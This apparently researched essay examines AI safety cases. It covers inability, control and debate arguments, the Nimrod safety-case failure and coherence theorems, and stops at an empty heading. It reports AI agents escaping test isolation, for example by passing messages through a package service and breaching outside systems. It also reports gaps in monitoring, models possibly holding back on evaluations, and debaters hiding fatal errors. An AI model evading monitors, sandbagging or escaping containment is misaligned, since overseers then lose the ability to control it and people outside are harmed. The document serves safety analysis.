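Two papers from 2024 did much to bring safety cases into AI. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- *Inability*: the model can't cause a catastrophe, whatever it or its users try.
- *Control*: the model might be able to cause one, but the measures around it, such as isolation and monitoring, would stop it.
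- *Trustworthiness*: the model could cause one but won't, because it behaves as its developers intend.
- *Deference*: the model is too powerful for people to judge, so they rely on AI advisers that have proved credible.

Developers can combine these arguments. Inability is the simplest, but it stops working as models improve.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) recommended safety cases to companies and regulators. They thought developers could already write rudimentary ones, but would probably need research breakthroughs to write safety cases for future systems. It is hard to predict how an AI model might cause harm, because its inner workings are opaque and people use it for many purposes. They also left open when developers should update a case after releasing a model.

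*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique based on safety engineering, argues that people working on AI safety cases pay too little attention to reducing hazards throughout a system's life. A case that nobody revisits after approval is more like a published proof, except that the system it describes keeps changing.

### What developers do now

In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wanted structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued, but acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes in detail.

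1. During research, OpenAI trains the model without internet access and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It doesn't yet trust alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend, to prevent harm by itself.
2. During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. OpenAI now relies more on alignment, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring.
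3. After release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users. Outsiders test the most capable models beforehand.

A safety review has to approve both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI starts with control and gradually adds trustworthiness.

Anthropic publishes something closer to a full safety case. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August makes eight numbered claims, most of them with supporting claims underneath. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's internal processing leads towards conduct that a fully informed, reasonable person would object to. As the writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument splits the expected harm into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects many situations, and unknown misalignment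 that affects only particular ones. For each part,

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent.

Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities, which are true by definition. All the uncertainty is therefore in the three factors, which Anthropic mostly describes in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely". The most important claim is Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (being good at hiding what they are doing). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

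Other organizations have published less that outsiders can check step by step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that Google DeepMind includes safety cases in its safety framework. It also notes that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made them a research topic in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies, but a policy only describes what a company plans to do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

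### An inability argument in eight steps

Suppose a developer wants to release a model, M, and argues that it can't break into well-defended computer networks by itself. Written out, the argument might go like this:

1. A released model could cause the disaster in question only by breaking into a well-defended network without human help.
2. Any model that can do this can also solve at least one task in a certain set of practice break-ins.
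3. M solved none of these tasks in testing.
4. If M could solve any of them, it would have done so in testing.
5. So M can't solve any of the tasks.
6. So M can't break into a well-defended network without human help.
7. The released version, with the tools its users will have, can do nothing relevant that the tested version couldn't.
8. So releasing M can't cause the disaster.

| Step | What supports it | Would a reviewer call it routine? | What falls if it fails |
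|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judgment about possible threats | Perhaps | 8 |
| 2 | Expert judgment about the tasks | Probably | 6 and 8 |
| 3 | Test records | Yes | 5, 6 and 8 |
| 4 | Evidence about how well the testers drew out M's ability | Yes | 5, 6 and 8 |
| 5 | Deduction from 3 and 4 | Yes | 6 and 8 |
| 6 | Deduction from 2 and 5 | Yes | 8 |
| 7 | Evidence about the release | Yes | 8 |
| 8 | Deduction from 1, 6 and 7 | Yes | The whole case |

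A proof assistant could check the deductions in steps 5, 6 and 8 almost instantly. These steps can fail only if one of the other five is wrong, and no proof assistant can check those five.

Step 4 looks standard because every inability argument needs it, but it assumes that the testers gave M good tools and clear instructions, that M didn't recognize the test and hold back, and that the testers let it try often enough. If M has a 1% chance of success on each try, it will fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 failures in a row, and an attacker who can try 10,000 times could succeed with a rate far below 1%.

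An error in any of the five evidential steps is fatal to the proof, but the result may still be true. For example, M may be harmless even if the tests were poor.

The argument has only five steps that can go wrong. If each failed independently at the 0.40% rate derived from Lamport's count, the chance of a flaw would be 2%, much lower than for a long proof. But that rate comes from steps in mathematical proofs, and nobody has measured the rate for claims such as "the tests drew out the model's full ability". If each of the five steps independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, the case would have a 23% chance of a flaw.

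Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes an inability claim. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as the previous model, and these may still prevent harm if the inability argument is wrong.

Inability claims can also stop being true. By September 2026, OpenAI could no longer make one about hacking. In *Path to Astra*, it concluded that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It had earlier said only that Astra might reach this level. Unlike a correct proof, an inability claim has to be argued again for each new model, and sometimes for an old model with better tools.

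### When the routine steps failed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for distributing software packages. They reached the internet through the same service.

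Monitoring might have caught this, but OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. That one mistake weakened two layers of protection, because it led OpenAI both to misjudge how well the model could escape and to leave it unmonitored.

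*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which Anthropic was mistaken about the test environment and Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

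Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. This result is reassuring, but the scan came after the incidents. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed the unintended access only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI, which weakens the argument that its monitoring would reveal a misaligned model.

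That argument is one of the main supports for Anthropic's claim that safeguards would probably limit the harm. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that Anthropic would catch it at least once. Suppose a plan needs 30 suspicious actions and monitors have a 10% chance of detecting each. If the chances are independent, the monitors will detect at least one 96% of the time. But if all 30 happen on a system that nobody monitors, the chance is zero. The conclusion therefore depends much more on whether the monitors share a blind spot than on the 10% figure.

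### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Safety cases have been used for longer in engineering, where the worst failures are well documented. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost of the safety case at £400,000.

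In his 2009 review of the accident, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of a catastrophic fire where fuel could reach a very hot air duct, was left both open and unclassified, and the Ministry's team later classed it as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that this duct was the most likely source of the fire.

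Anyone who read the list of hazards could have found these gaps. People overlooked them because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. The rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call", but the fleet kept flying. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings in the company's own procedures.

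A good record is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats the review's point that someone judging only by past incidents could have called the space shuttle *Challenger* or the Piper Alpha oil platform safe the day before its disaster.

Anthropic's risk arguments also draw on past experience. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) and its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) both include the heading "Experience with prior models", and the August report uses such experience to support its third claim. Unlike the people who assumed that the Nimrod was safe, Anthropic has plenty of other evidence. But a new model differs from its predecessors more than an aircraft changes in a year, and Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities and behavior as a limitation of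 its case.

### How many fallacies do safety cases contain?

The Nimrod case is notorious, so it can't show how common flaws are. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked at three safety cases that were not known failures. Two reviewers read each one separately and then agreed on which of their objections were real fallacies.

| Safety case | Length reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
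|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Most of the fallacies in the first case were instances of one bad inference that the argument repeated. Reviewer A flagged it a few times and then stopped, which explains some of the difference between the two reviewers. But they also found 13 fallacies of other types, and none of these was on both lists. If two careful readers overlap so little, a third would probably find more.

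For example, the first case included the claim that there was enough evidence that the training for flight crews was valid. Three of the four supporting statements showed only that somebody had specified parts of the training. A reader who sees four boxes under a claim may easily assume that all four support it.

The airspace case contained a more familiar mistake. It argued that each region was safe and concluded that the whole airspace was too, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Kempe made the same kind of mistake when he combined two colour swaps that were legal only separately. An AI developer could repeat it by testing agents one at a time and then releasing them in teams.

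We can't tell from these counts what share of the fallacies were fatal, because Greenwell and colleagues studied the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems. They chose cases that non-specialists could follow, and two of the three were preliminary. Adding a sentence or a missing test result would probably fix some of the fallacies. Still, 45 fallacies in 33 pages suggest that safety arguments contain far more gaps per page than published proofs do.

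### Why mathematics may be too optimistic a guide

Mathematicians could repair many flawed proofs because the theorems were true, and they had often chosen to prove those theorems because they had independent reasons to believe them. An AI developer usually starts with a model it has already built and wants to release, then looks for an argument that releasing it is safe. The developer has not selected that claim for its plausibility in the same way. So even if most flawed proofs have true conclusions, we can't infer that most flawed safety cases do.

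Developers also want their conclusions to be true, as mathematicians do, but a developer may lose far more money if a case fails and often has more control over who reviews it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, whereas a mathematician can't normally veto the publication of a criticism of a proof. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

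But Anthropic's report is more than advocacy. Mowshowitz, who disputes several of its claims, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming facts when it didn't have to.

The most important difference is that a flaw in a safety case can harm people before anyone fixes it. Kempe's proof stood for 11 years without hurting anybody. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its normal practice. It has since stopped doing so, which protects people in future tests but doesn't help those the nine runs affected.

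### Why safety cases may survive their flaws

Unlike a proof, which has to work by logic alone, a safety case can use separate evidence. OpenAI's monitoring provided some in September 2026, when an agent in training that was supposed to be cut off from the internet sent questions to an outside chatbot. It did so through a badly configured DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, though stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

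The claim that isolation would hold was false, but the monitoring still worked. Similarly, the classification of finite simple groups had a second route available when Walter's proof failed. In July, however, one mistake had weakened both layers.

Outside assessors can also supply separate evidence if they have enough access. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and expected the public version to eventually resemble the later one. In November, OpenAI announced that it was letting METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These assessors can look for problems that a reader of the finished argument would never see.

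The claims in safety cases are also weaker than theorems. One counterexample refutes a theorem, but a claim that the risk is "low" can still hold after a few incidents. After the recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Cryptographers repaired GCM's security proof in much the same way, by accepting a larger bound on the attacker's chance of success.

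But GCM's new bound was a number that anyone could check, whereas it's hard to say what evidence would refute "somewhat likely to be mitigated". That vagueness makes the claim less useful to someone deciding whether to release a model. Small revisions may also leave the original argument unexamined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's November update on alignment risk as a "delta", a list of changes to the earlier assessment. Any flaw in the unchanged parts carries over.

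### Mathematics or security proofs?

Broken security proofs are the closer comparison. Like a new encryption scheme, a new model has no long record of safe use. Attackers will search for an exception that the argument missed, and a misaligned model might do the same.

The arguments also have a similar form. Step 2 of the inability argument links a real break-in to the practice tasks, much as the reduction in a security proof links breaking the scheme to solving a hard problem. But a cryptographer has a proof of the link and decades of failed attempts on the hard problem, while the AI developer has only expert judgment and a limited period of testing. Inability arguments are therefore probably less reliable than security proofs, and at least four of the ten errors that Nandi's group found in security proofs were fatal to the results.

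That count covers only proofs already known to contain errors, so it doesn't give a failure rate for AI safety cases. But it suggests that a reviewer who finds a serious gap in a safety case shouldn't assume the conclusion is true anyway.

A gap also matters less when the model is far from being dangerous. If M fails at tasks much easier than a real break-in, even with good tools and many attempts, a flaw in step 2 or step 4 would have to be large to reverse the conclusion. M's failures at these easier tasks are independent evidence for the conclusion, like the coloured maps that supported Kempe's theorem. For a model close to the threshold, as Astra was in August, slightly better tools or one more round of testing could overturn the conclusion.

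## Which theoretical arguments about alignment have rested on an unchecked step?

Most AI safety cases rest on tests and expert judgment, but some proposals for aligning AI also rest on theorems. Critics have had time to find weak steps in two arguments based on theorems. One supports training AI models through debate. The other claims that capable agents must maximize expected utility, meaning they choose whatever gives the best average result, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

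### Debate between two models

Developers train models partly by having people rate their answers, which stops working when people can't tell which answers are right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models against each other. Both models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the model that gave the most useful true information. In one example, one model, Alice, recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether Bob is right about the express service.

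The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question, but they also offered a theorem from complexity theory. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

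The proof takes two sentences, because a standard theorem already describes PSPACE problems as games of alternating moves. Counting primes shows how it works. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many there are up to 512. If she correctly says 97, she is claiming 76 for the upper half, which has only 75, so Bob challenges that half. After repeating this for ten halvings, Alice is wrong about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

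To choose the right half, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. Counting them is easy up to 1,024 but far beyond any computer for numbers with hundreds of digits. Irving and colleagues openly assumed that the models had unlimited computing power, and they described the complexity results as "analogies only". The theorem is correct under that assumption, but it doesn't show that real models could do what Bob does.

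### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A logical version shows how to build one. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to argue for a false statement F. They pick a statement A that neither debater can settle, then claim that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first claim is false. The debater then defends each claim by splitting it in two in a similar way, using another unsettled statement.

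After ten rounds of splitting each claim in two, exactly one of the 1,024 resulting claims is false. A judge who checks 100 at random will miss it about 90% of the time. The honest debater can say only that each claim has a small chance of being false, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument of that length. Referees face a similar difficulty with routine steps in proofs, but in a debate an opponent has deliberately hidden the fatal error.

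The problem revealed an assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, which would let them check every claim. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those whose full argument is short enough for a debater to write out and a judge to check. Most complexity theorists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

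Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier. The new finding was that people could exploit it in ordinary language, but there is little evidence of how often they can. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in such arguments was told "Not systematically".

### Writing out the whole argument

One repair is to make one debater, Alice, write out every step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the other debater, Bob, then names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can always win with little more work than the computation takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

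This simple version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. A second theorem allows their answers to vary, but it requires the computation to be stable. If the chance of a "yes" to each question changes by at most δ, the chance that the whole computation ends in "yes" must change by at most Kδ, for a fixed number K. Without this limit, small errors could add up, and a shift of 0.1 percentage points in each of 1,000 steps could, in the worst case, reverse the conclusion. With it, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

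The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. But even for K = 1, the judge must detect an error of 1/600 in a probability, and the constants in the paper imply about 20 million human judgments of the disputed step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized this second theorem in Lean, mainly to learn the language. Their Lean version takes its random numbers from outside the debate, whereas in the printed protocol the debaters generate them together. Some constants also differ, and the paper tells readers to trust the Lean ones. The formalization does not cover the other theorems, including those in which Alice must find a solution as well as defend it. Lean also cannot check whether real human judgments are stable, or whether models can predict them well enough.

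The repair also gives up much of what made debate attractive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can check may be too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The repair therefore works only for a narrower class of problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead explores having a single model prove its answer to the judge without an opponent.

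### Letting the critic be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to splitting claims into smaller ones, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to debate next and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
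4. They repeat this with smaller and smaller subclaims. Alice earns a reward when Bob's estimates in one round conflict with those in the next in the direction she predicted.
5. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

If Bob knows that one of ten subclaims is false but not which, he can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will usually pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points.

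The main theorem has two parts. *Completeness* guarantees an honest Alice a minimum payoff against any Bob if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. *Soundness* limits a dishonest Alice's payoff. For any strategy she uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to roughly that minimum multiplied by her share of correct answers, so an Alice who is right 80% of the time would get about 80% of the minimum. Soundness does not require stability, so an unstable argument makes the method less useful without making it less safe.

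Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, as long as each round has few subclaims. But the proof constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody can run, because every step uses the true answers. This validly proves that a good Bob exists, but it doesn't show that training would find him.

### The error in the 2025 theorem

In July 2026, a corrected version of the paper acknowledged an error in the main theorem, which three of its authors had found and fixed. The problem was the definition of stability, which originally covered only estimates that stay close to the truth whatever the answers to earlier subclaims. The corrected definition covers any estimates that give each subclaim roughly the right probability overall, even if the errors tend to occur together.

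Suppose Alice has five true subclaims, and Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. If her conclusion needs any three of the five to be true, independent errors would overturn it about 0.001% of the time. But if Bob claims that errors always come in threes, the conclusion fails 1.67% of the time, even though each subclaim still has a 1% chance of being false. If the conclusion needs all five subclaims, Bob can claim that the errors never coincide, and it fails 5% of the time.

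The corrected theorem measures stability by ρ, the ratio of the largest possible error in the conclusion to the error in each subclaim. Here ρ is 5/3 for the first argument and 5 for the second. It is at least 1 if the conclusion depends on the subclaims at all, whereas the original theorem assumed a value of 1/2 under its own definition.

The new proof multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round. If Bob's estimate for the main claim is wrong, either it conflicts with his estimates for the subclaims and Alice can collect at once, or his estimate for at least one subclaim is off by at least 1/ρ of the original error. The next round penalizes an error of any given size ρ times as heavily, so he gains nothing by moving the error into a subclaim.

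A large ρ makes training slow. Over ten rounds, getting a useful signal would take on the order of 165 debates when ρ is 5/3, but nearly ten million when ρ is 5, about as many as if Bob challenged subclaims at random. Mathematical proofs are usually like the second case, because they depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for claims supported by many pieces of evidence.

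The repair kept most of the method but changed one of the theorem's conditions, so the gap was, strictly speaking, fatal to the proof of the theorem as first stated. The proof assistant Lean seems to have helped, since the corrected paper thanks it for rejecting one author's "incomplete understandings of earlier versions of the proof".

The 2025 version also described a way to make unstable arguments stable by taking a majority vote among several independent pieces of evidence for each claim. When three studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance of a wrong majority falls to 2.8% if they are independent, but stays at 10% if they all rely on the same faulty data. The protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent, and here safety does depend on that. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines this problem, though its author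 does not work on debate and specialists had not checked the argument.

### What the debate safety case still needs

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how these theorems might fit into a safety case. In the sketch, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest. The case has four main claims, and the theorems support only part of it.

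| Claim | What the theorems provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | A definition of good play | Whether training reaches it, and whether the agent holds back during training |
| Good play means that the agent is mostly honest | A proof, under the stated conditions | Whether real arguments are stable and human judgments are sound |
| The agent stays honest during deployment | Nothing | Whether continued training prevents it from changing |
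| The setting can tolerate some errors | A limit on the average error rate | Whether a few errors could be disastrous |

The last row matters because the theorems limit only the average error rate. If that limit is 0.5%, an agent that answers a million questions could still get 5,000 wrong, and it might choose the 5,000 where sabotage does the most damage.

The links between claims also need checking. The sketch normally requires a "side-claim" explaining why a group of subclaims is enough to support the claim above it, unless they logically imply it. But it also omits the side-claim in some cases where the subclaims would strictly imply the claim only if they were rephrased. This is reasonable in a sketch, but a reviewer of a finished case should ask to see the rephrased version.

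Buhl and her co-authors write that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the sketch has many more holes to fill, including systematic errors by human judges and information that debaters might hide in their subclaims. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but the results were not encouraging.

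### Must capable agents maximize expected utility?

The second argument is about the goals of advanced AI systems. Many writers on AI safety have claimed that an agent which can't be described as maximizing expected utility will sometimes choose a *dominated* strategy, one worse than another available strategy by the agent's own preferences. They concluded that capable agents should end up as expected utility maximizers, because such agents would avoid these losses. They often attributed the first step to "coherence theorems" without saying which ones.

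*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) argued that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, meaning ones that leave them worse off than an available alternative. People had been discussing arguments that rely on such a theorem for about fifteen years. The best-known candidate, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, shows that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet certain conditions. It doesn't cover dominated strategies, so the argument also needs a proof that violating any of those conditions exposes the agent to losses.

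For some conditions, it is fairly easy to show how violating them could leave an agent worse off. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with and less money. The difficult condition is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a violin and a camera. It prefers the violin to the same violin with a scratch, but it also has no preference between the scratched violin and the camera. It can't be exactly indifferent between the violin and the camera, because then it would prefer the camera to the scratched violin. Its preferences are therefore incomplete. The usual argument is that such an agent might swap the violin for the camera, then the camera for the scratched violin, and end up with something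 worse than it started with.

Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the good violin, it refuses the scratched one and keeps the camera. The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences or to complete them. Sami Petersen later formalized a rule of this kind and proved that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from dominated strategies.

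LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page lists much of the debate. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied with *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which proves a result of the disputed kind in a deliberately simple setting. They also argued that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. Such an agent resembles a committee that acts only when nobody objects. If its members are a musician and a photographer, both might gain, on average, by agreeing in advance that each will give way in certain trades, and each such agreement fills in a missing preference.

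This reply is about what agents will tend to become, so it doesn't make the original theorem valid. It could still be right about AI systems, depending on how training shapes their preferences. Thornley's rule has a drawback too, because the agent must remember what it turned down. After refusing the scratched violin, it also temporarily behaves as if it preferred the camera.

Rohin Shah had raised a different objection in 2018. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives a high score to that behavior and zero to everything else. So even a valid coherence theorem would not show that an AI will pursue long-term goals in the world, which is the conclusion that matters most for safety.

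### What happened to each gap

| Unchecked step | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Real debaters can find flaws as well as unlimited ones can (2018) | The theorem stands; later work narrowed its practical reach |
| The original stability condition is enough for prover-estimator debate (2025) | Fatal to the proof as first stated; repaired by changing the condition |
| The evidence in a majority vote is independent | Open |
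| Agents with incomplete preferences can't avoid dominated strategies | Fatal to the general claim; weaker versions are disputed |

Only the 2025 stability error was a mistake inside a published proof, and it is the only one that Lean could have been expected to catch. The other problems came from applying a theorem to real models or citing one that didn't exist, so checking the proofs alone would miss most of the problems in this small collection.

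Four gaps are far too few to estimate how often alignment theory fails. Of the three main debate papers, one has a reported error in its main theorem. If we treat the papers as a random sample and start with no view about the error rate, the 95% range for that rate is 7% to 81%. Even that range is too narrow, because the three papers share authors and nobody has reported checking all their proofs equally closely. Critics also have more reason to write about broken arguments than sound ones.

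## How should a safety case treat the steps its reviewers call routine?

Critics took two years to expose the unrealistic assumption behind the first debate theorem, and much longer to challenge the coherence argument. The reviewers of a safety case may have only a few weeks before the developer wants to release the model. They can't check every step with equal care, but they have better ways to choose which steps to check closely than by how doubtful each one looks.

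### Writing the steps out

In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) recommends replacing paragraphs of proof with numbered steps, each with its own justification. If a justification isn't obvious, the proof writer splits it into smaller numbered steps. To decide how far to go, Lamport imagines a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion.

His example comes from Michael Spivak's calculus textbook, which proves that a function f is increasing on an interval if its derivative f′ is positive there. Spivak takes two points a < b in the interval and states that f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) for some x between them. Because f′(x) and b − a are both positive, f(b) must be larger than f(a). The statement about x follows from the Mean Value Theorem, which the proof doesn't mention. Lamport expands it like this:

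- **2.** For some x between a and b, f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a).
  - **2.1.** f is differentiable from a to b. *Why?* It is differentiable on the whole interval, which contains a and b.
  - **2.2.** f is continuous from a to b. *Why?* Step 2.1, and an earlier theorem that differentiable functions are continuous.
  - **2.3.** Step 2 follows. *Why?* Steps 2.1 and 2.2, and the Mean Value Theorem.

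Spivak's proof omitted step 2.2, and so did Lamport's first numbered version of the proof. The omission is harmless here, but an author who cites a theorem without checking its conditions can make the same omission in a proof where a condition fails.

Step 4 of the inability argument for the model M was "If M could solve any of the practice tasks, it would have done so in testing". We can expand it in the same way:

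- **4.1.** The testers gave M tools as good as its users will have.
- **4.2.** M did not recognize the tests and hold back.
- **4.3.** The testers ran each task often enough to reveal a low success rate.
- **4.4.** Nothing else kept M from succeeding.

Each line now needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can see which lines have none. Similarly, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends attaching a side-claim to a step in a safety case to record the conditions the step depends on, because these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

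The main drawbacks are length and effort. Lamport's numbered version of Spivak's short proof takes up about 40% more space, and a referee called the long proofs in one of his papers "very tedious". Lamport also says that structured proofs make eliminating errors "possible, not inevitable", and the method can't catch an error that the author firmly believes. One mathematician wrote out a numbered version of a flawed textbook proof and still missed the error. He found it only after hours of work, while typing up the proof for Lamport to read.

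### Ranking steps by what depends on them

Once the steps are visible, reviewers can suppose each one in turn is false, cross out every claim that depends on it, and ask how much danger would follow. This takes a few hours for a short argument. Ranking the steps by that danger can give a very different order from ranking them by how doubtful they look.

Suppose step A has a 20% chance of being wrong, but other safeguards cover the same danger, so its failure would raise the chance of a disaster by only 1 in 10,000. Step B has a 1% chance of being wrong, but its failure would raise the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10. Step A then adds 0.002 percentage points to the overall risk, and step B adds 0.1, which is 50 times as much. A reviewer who starts with the most doubtful step would check A first.

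*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) proposes ranking defeaters by their effect on confidence in the top claim, their effect on the argument's logic, the chance that they turn out to be right, and the work needed to settle them. This is sensible, but reviewers are likely to underestimate the chance that a defeater is right when the step it challenges looks familiar. One precaution is to set a minimum for that chance, such as 1%, and go below it only for steps that have been checked.

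Aircraft software already gets more checking where failure would be worse. According to Rushby's (2017) summary, the DO-178C standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and requires someone other than the developer to check 33 of them. For Level D software, which is much less critical, it sets 26 objectives and requires independent checks for five.

Ranking can't help with a step that nobody wrote down. Before the Castle Bravo test, no list of the model's steps would have included "lithium-7 will not react".

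### Auditing steps at random

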